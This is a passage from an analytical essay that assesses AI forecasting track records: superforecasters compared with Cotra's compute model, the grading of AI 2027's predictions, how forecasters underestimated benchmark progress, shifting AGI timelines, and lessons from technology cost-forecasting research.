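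The superforecasters' three rates multiply to about twofold annual growth in effective compute, compared with 10.7-fold for Crox. A gap of ten orders of magnitude would take 34 years to close at the superforecasters' rate and 10 years at Crox's. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first two forecasts are averages up to 2050 and spending can't double every seven months until then.

The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million in 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate. Two years before the tournament began, Cotra had guessed $1 billion for 2025, and the 2026 retrospective on her report judged her close on spending. The superforecasters and Cotra also differed on the price of compute, partly because the superforecasters had to predict retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts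 that large companies get. But some superforecasters also started from old data and unknowingly predicted that compute would cost more in future than it already did.

They did better than Cotra on efficiency, although they were forecasting only image recognition, and both forecasts turned out too slow.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 for transformative AI instead of 2050. Most of the 40-year difference comes from spending and chip prices, which outsiders can estimate fairly well. These inputs matter as well as the guessed compute requirement, because people can also be badly wrong about quantities they could have looked up.

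### Capabilities: grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that their goal was "predictive accuracy", and they filled the scenario with numbers that others could check. In February 2026, two of them graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). For each quantity, they compared the actual pace of change with the scenario's. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

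The single figure combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion. OpenAI reached the predicted valuation of $500 billion four months late.

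The overall figure also depends on how the graders average. They first averaged within categories such as compute and revenue, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of the 15 were about compute, and the graders didn't want compute to count for nearly half the score. Their reason is sensible, but the choice changes the dates the figure implies. If the world kept moving at 0.58 of the scenario's pace, an event the scenario put at the start of 2027 would happen around April 2028, compared with around May 2027 at 0.84.

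For METR's 80% time horizon, the graders had to decide which curve counted as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors had mistakenly published. The first figure is a fairer measure of the model's accuracy, but the second is fairer to readers, who had seen only the published curve.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue in particular had kept growing fast. But the forecasters had also dropped older predictions from the comparison, including mid-2025 benchmark scores. That removed the poor SWE-bench result, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the new selection. They named public awareness of AI as their biggest error, though they wondered whether they had chosen a bad survey question. They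 had also expected China's government to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hadn't happened.

AI's effect on the speed of research is the measure most relevant to arrival dates, and its grade has been the least stable. In February, the authors judged it to be behind the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its value at the start of the scenario. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they judged it to be five months ahead. Most of the other quantities have published figures, but the authors had to estimate both the starting value and the result for this one.

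A scenario can also be on schedule for its first 18 months and wrong about what follows. In *AI 2027*, the dramatic events result from AI taking over AI research, and most of the predictions graded so far concern the time before that.

### Capabilities: who underestimated progress?

Benjamin Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and had since joined LEAP, a panel whose members regularly make forecasts about AI. His comparison includes two benchmarks, FrontierMath for very hard mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro for competitive programming.

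| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
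| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd expected faster progress than most, but still underestimated it on the two benchmarks and in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in 2054, about 30 years later. AI solved one in less than two years.

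Company leaders were the only group mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. That is a good record compared with the other groups, but taking up to three times as long as predicted would matter a great deal for a forecast of several years.

Todd attributes the errors partly to uncertainty about the trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Todd also misread low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may be much closer to a high score than it looks.

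The choice of questions makes the record look more one-sided than it is. Forecasters like benchmarks because they give a clear answer, but benchmarks mostly cover work that a computer can mark, which is where AI has improved fastest. The rows of the table also aren't independent tests, because better training on problems with checkable answers probably explains the results in both mathematics and programming. Progress is harder to train for in the economy, and most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

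Other sets of questions give a more mixed picture:

- In a survey about the end of 2025 that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified.
- Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters there underestimated benchmark progress, but they overestimated growth in compute and in several measures of research output.
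- Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* went back to a survey in which 352 AI researchers had dated 32 milestones. Six years later, the overall verdict on their forecasts was "just right".

It would therefore be a mistake to bring every forecast forward just because recent ones underestimated progress. The case for doing so is strongest for benchmarks with checkable answers. To forecast an arrival date, the forecaster also has to know how much those benchmarks matter for AGI.

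### Arrival dates: old predictions that look good now

Some early forecasts of AGI seem to have held up well. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based their dates on the computation done by the human brain, as Cotra later did. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 was wrong, and in 1999 he changed it to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the method's record as surprisingly good, at least compared with other people's expectations at the time.

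But people remember these predictions partly because they now look plausible. Suppose 20 people in 2000 had predicted dates spaced evenly from 2005 to 2100. If AGI came at any time in that period, one of them would be right to within two and a half years, even if all 20 had chosen at random. To judge the method, someone would need a list of everyone who used it, drawn up without knowing how AI would develop. Moravec's two forecasts show that one person can get very different results from the same basic approach.

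A forecast might also get the date right but the mechanism wrong. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg expected hardware to catch up with the brain, but in most simulations of the AI Futures Model, software supplies most of the progress towards AGI. If AGI arrives in 2028, Kurzweil and Legg will deserve credit for taking the trend in computing seriously when few others did, but the date alone won't show that comparing computers with brains was the right way to use that trend.

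### Arrival dates: answers that change with the question

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better should be able to do every job. Some respondents may have been thinking of jobs where customers want a human, or of slow adoption by employers, but those seem weak reasons for a 69-year gap.

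The answers also varied greatly with the form of the question. The organisers asked some researchers how likely a milestone was by a given year, and others by which year it would reach a stated probability, which are two ways of asking for the same probability curve. The surveys also conflict with each other. In 2023, the median researcher expected machines to do everything better than people by 2047, but a year later the median for solving one famous mathematics problem was 2054. Differences between the two samples probably don't fully explain this conflict.

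Superforecasters had similar trouble in the 2022 tournament. Their median forecast was a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance by 2100, even though any such year by 2070 would also count towards the later date. They also put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, while Cotra's model, run with their inputs, gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by then.

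When answers conflict like this, most respondents probably haven't worked out a forecast in advance and are producing one when asked. With 1,000 answers, the organisers can measure the median response to a particular wording very accurately but still learn little about when AGI will arrive.

### How two forecasters changed their minds

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo have documented their views much better than most forecasters have. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, defined here as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project announced in April 2026.

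| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

In January 2026, newspapers reported that a leading expert had delayed his forecast of doom. Several overstated the change by comparing 2027, the year the scenario's authors thought most likely, with a new median or a new model's output. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later since the scenario came out.

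The forecasts for coding then moved the other way. Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier. In a forecast published with colleagues in August, Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, with a median of January 2030. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues all thought the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

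Is this a good way to respond to evidence, or a sign of an unstable method? Probability theory offers a rough test. If a forecaster is well calibrated and starts with a probability *p* that something will happen, then:

expected sum of squared changes until the outcome is known = *p* × (1 − *p*)

The simpler *AI 2027* method gave a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected version gave 30%. Suppose a forecaster had followed those figures and then gone up to 60% (an invented value) in November 2026. The squared changes, 0.0625 and 0.09, add up to about 0.15. This is below the 0.25 that the formula gives for a forecast starting at 55%, so a forecaster can change a forecast this much without overreacting. But judging whether a forecaster changes their forecasts too much or too little would require averaging over many of them.

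If forecasters can predict which way they will next change their minds, they should change them now. From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland recorded five changes to his median, all to earlier dates. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. This is weak evidence that he was reacting too slowly.

The reasons for these changes matter more than their size. The 2026 changes followed new evidence, such as METR's measurements, the growth of Claude Code and the report on Anthropic, while those in 2025 came largely from revisions to the forecasters' own models. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because he was convinced by the RE-Bench method, which the group later dropped. Lifland moved his to 2033 that July, after the corrections to the *AI 2027* code and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers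 down, and then to 2035 in November, based on early results from the new model.

The new model gave later dates largely because it assigned AI a smaller effect on the speed of research. METR's report on Anthropic then implied a much larger speedup than the new model had predicted. If METR is right, the group's most careful modelling moved this part of the forecast in the wrong direction. The old model's earlier dates weren't a forecasting success either, since they came partly from a bug.

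Even AGI's arrival may not settle whose forecast was best. Until August 2026, the authors hadn't agreed on whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed development down. They now predict what would happen without a slowdown. If governments or companies delay AGI, the authors can fairly say that their condition wasn't met, and nobody will be able to observe the date they were predicting.

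### Evidence from other technologies

Researchers in other fields can compare many past forecasts with outcomes, because solar panels, transistors and chemicals all have long price histories. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules for predicting costs on 62 technologies. They made each forecast using only data from before a chosen past date, then compared it with what happened. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, did best. A general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did about as well.

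Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the cost changes by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, the typical error of a forecast is:

*K* × √((*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*))

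Here *K* is the usual size of the yearly shocks, *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and *τ* is the number of years ahead being forecast. Inside the brackets, the *τ* term comes from future shocks and the *τ*² ÷ *m* term comes from error in the estimated trend. The second term is larger when the forecast extends further ahead than the data go back. The table applies the formula to transistors, using ten years of data. Their price fell by about 39% a year, with a *K* of 0.24.

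| Years ahead | Typical error in price | The same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | factor of 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | factor of 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | factor of 8.2 | 4.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on thousands of forecasts for 53 technologies. It described the forecast errors well once they allowed for one year's shock carrying over into the next. The approach gives a range based on how wrong similar forecasts have been instead of how unsure someone feels, and forecasters of AGI lack such a range.

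The formula applies well to inputs such as chip prices, but less clearly to time horizons. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks. If that relationship held at the recent growth rate of METR's time horizons, a forecaster with six years of data who expects a threshold to be reached in three years should allow for a typical error of about two years. But time horizons are growing almost three times as fast as DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the dataset, so even that range is partly a guess. It also leaves out uncertainty about the threshold itself, because there are no past AGIs from which to estimate how far off people's thresholds usually are.

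Farmer and Lafond also excluded 13 technologies that weren't clearly improving, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. They could identify these technologies because they had the full history. Someone forecasting the price of nuclear power in its early years couldn't have known to exclude it, and experts underestimated its cost by about a factor of three for decades.

The price data also show that related methods can make very similar errors. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law nearly always missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. The same may be true of the three extrapolations for the Automated Coder.

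### Are experts better than formulas?

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' forecasts of energy costs with forecasts from formulas such as Wright's law. For the six technologies with both kinds of forecast, they checked the forecasts against 2019 costs. The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' medians were closer for five of the six. The experts' ranges tended to be too narrow.

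Costs fell faster than both methods predicted in five of the six cases. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers warn against a general conclusion, since the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead and the technologies were related. Other expert forecasts for similar technologies have also been too pessimistic. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts put the price of truck batteries at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind specialists in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what specialists had predicted five years earlier.

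This result is better evidence for extending measured trends than for the claim that models beat intuition. The formulas that won had no guessed inputs, whereas the AI Futures Model has many, and a model whose inputs come from people's judgement is partly a form of expert elicitation. The result supports using data for chip prices and training costs, but it doesn't show which method is better when there is no history to fit, which is usually why analysts turn to experts.

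Experts may forecast better when asked about things they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a new technology's design is and how much customers need it customised. Researchers then look up how fast the costs of similar technologies fell. When they tried this on wind and solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. For AI, researchers might ask engineers which parts of their work current systems can't do, instead of when AGI will arrive. But they couldn't then look up how long such gaps took to close, because there are no earlier cases of AGI.

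The last body of evidence concerns how forecasters adjust a model's answer. Companies that supply shops often use software to predict demand, then let staff change the result. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts in four such companies and found that staff made too many adjustments. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales.

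This applies only loosely to AGI forecasts. Staff in those companies adjust thousands of forecasts and soon learn the actual sales, so researchers could measure their bias and correct for it. Lifland has adjusted a handful of AGI forecasts and doesn't yet know the outcome of any of them. It is also unclear whether an earlier date counts as optimistic, since a forecaster might hope for AGI soon or fear it.

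Lifland's own example shows how little can be learned without outcomes. At the end of 2025, he thought he had been right to choose a later date for the superhuman coder than his model's December 2028. By November 2026, he expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, which would make the model's unadjusted date the better of the two, though his next forecast could reverse that again.
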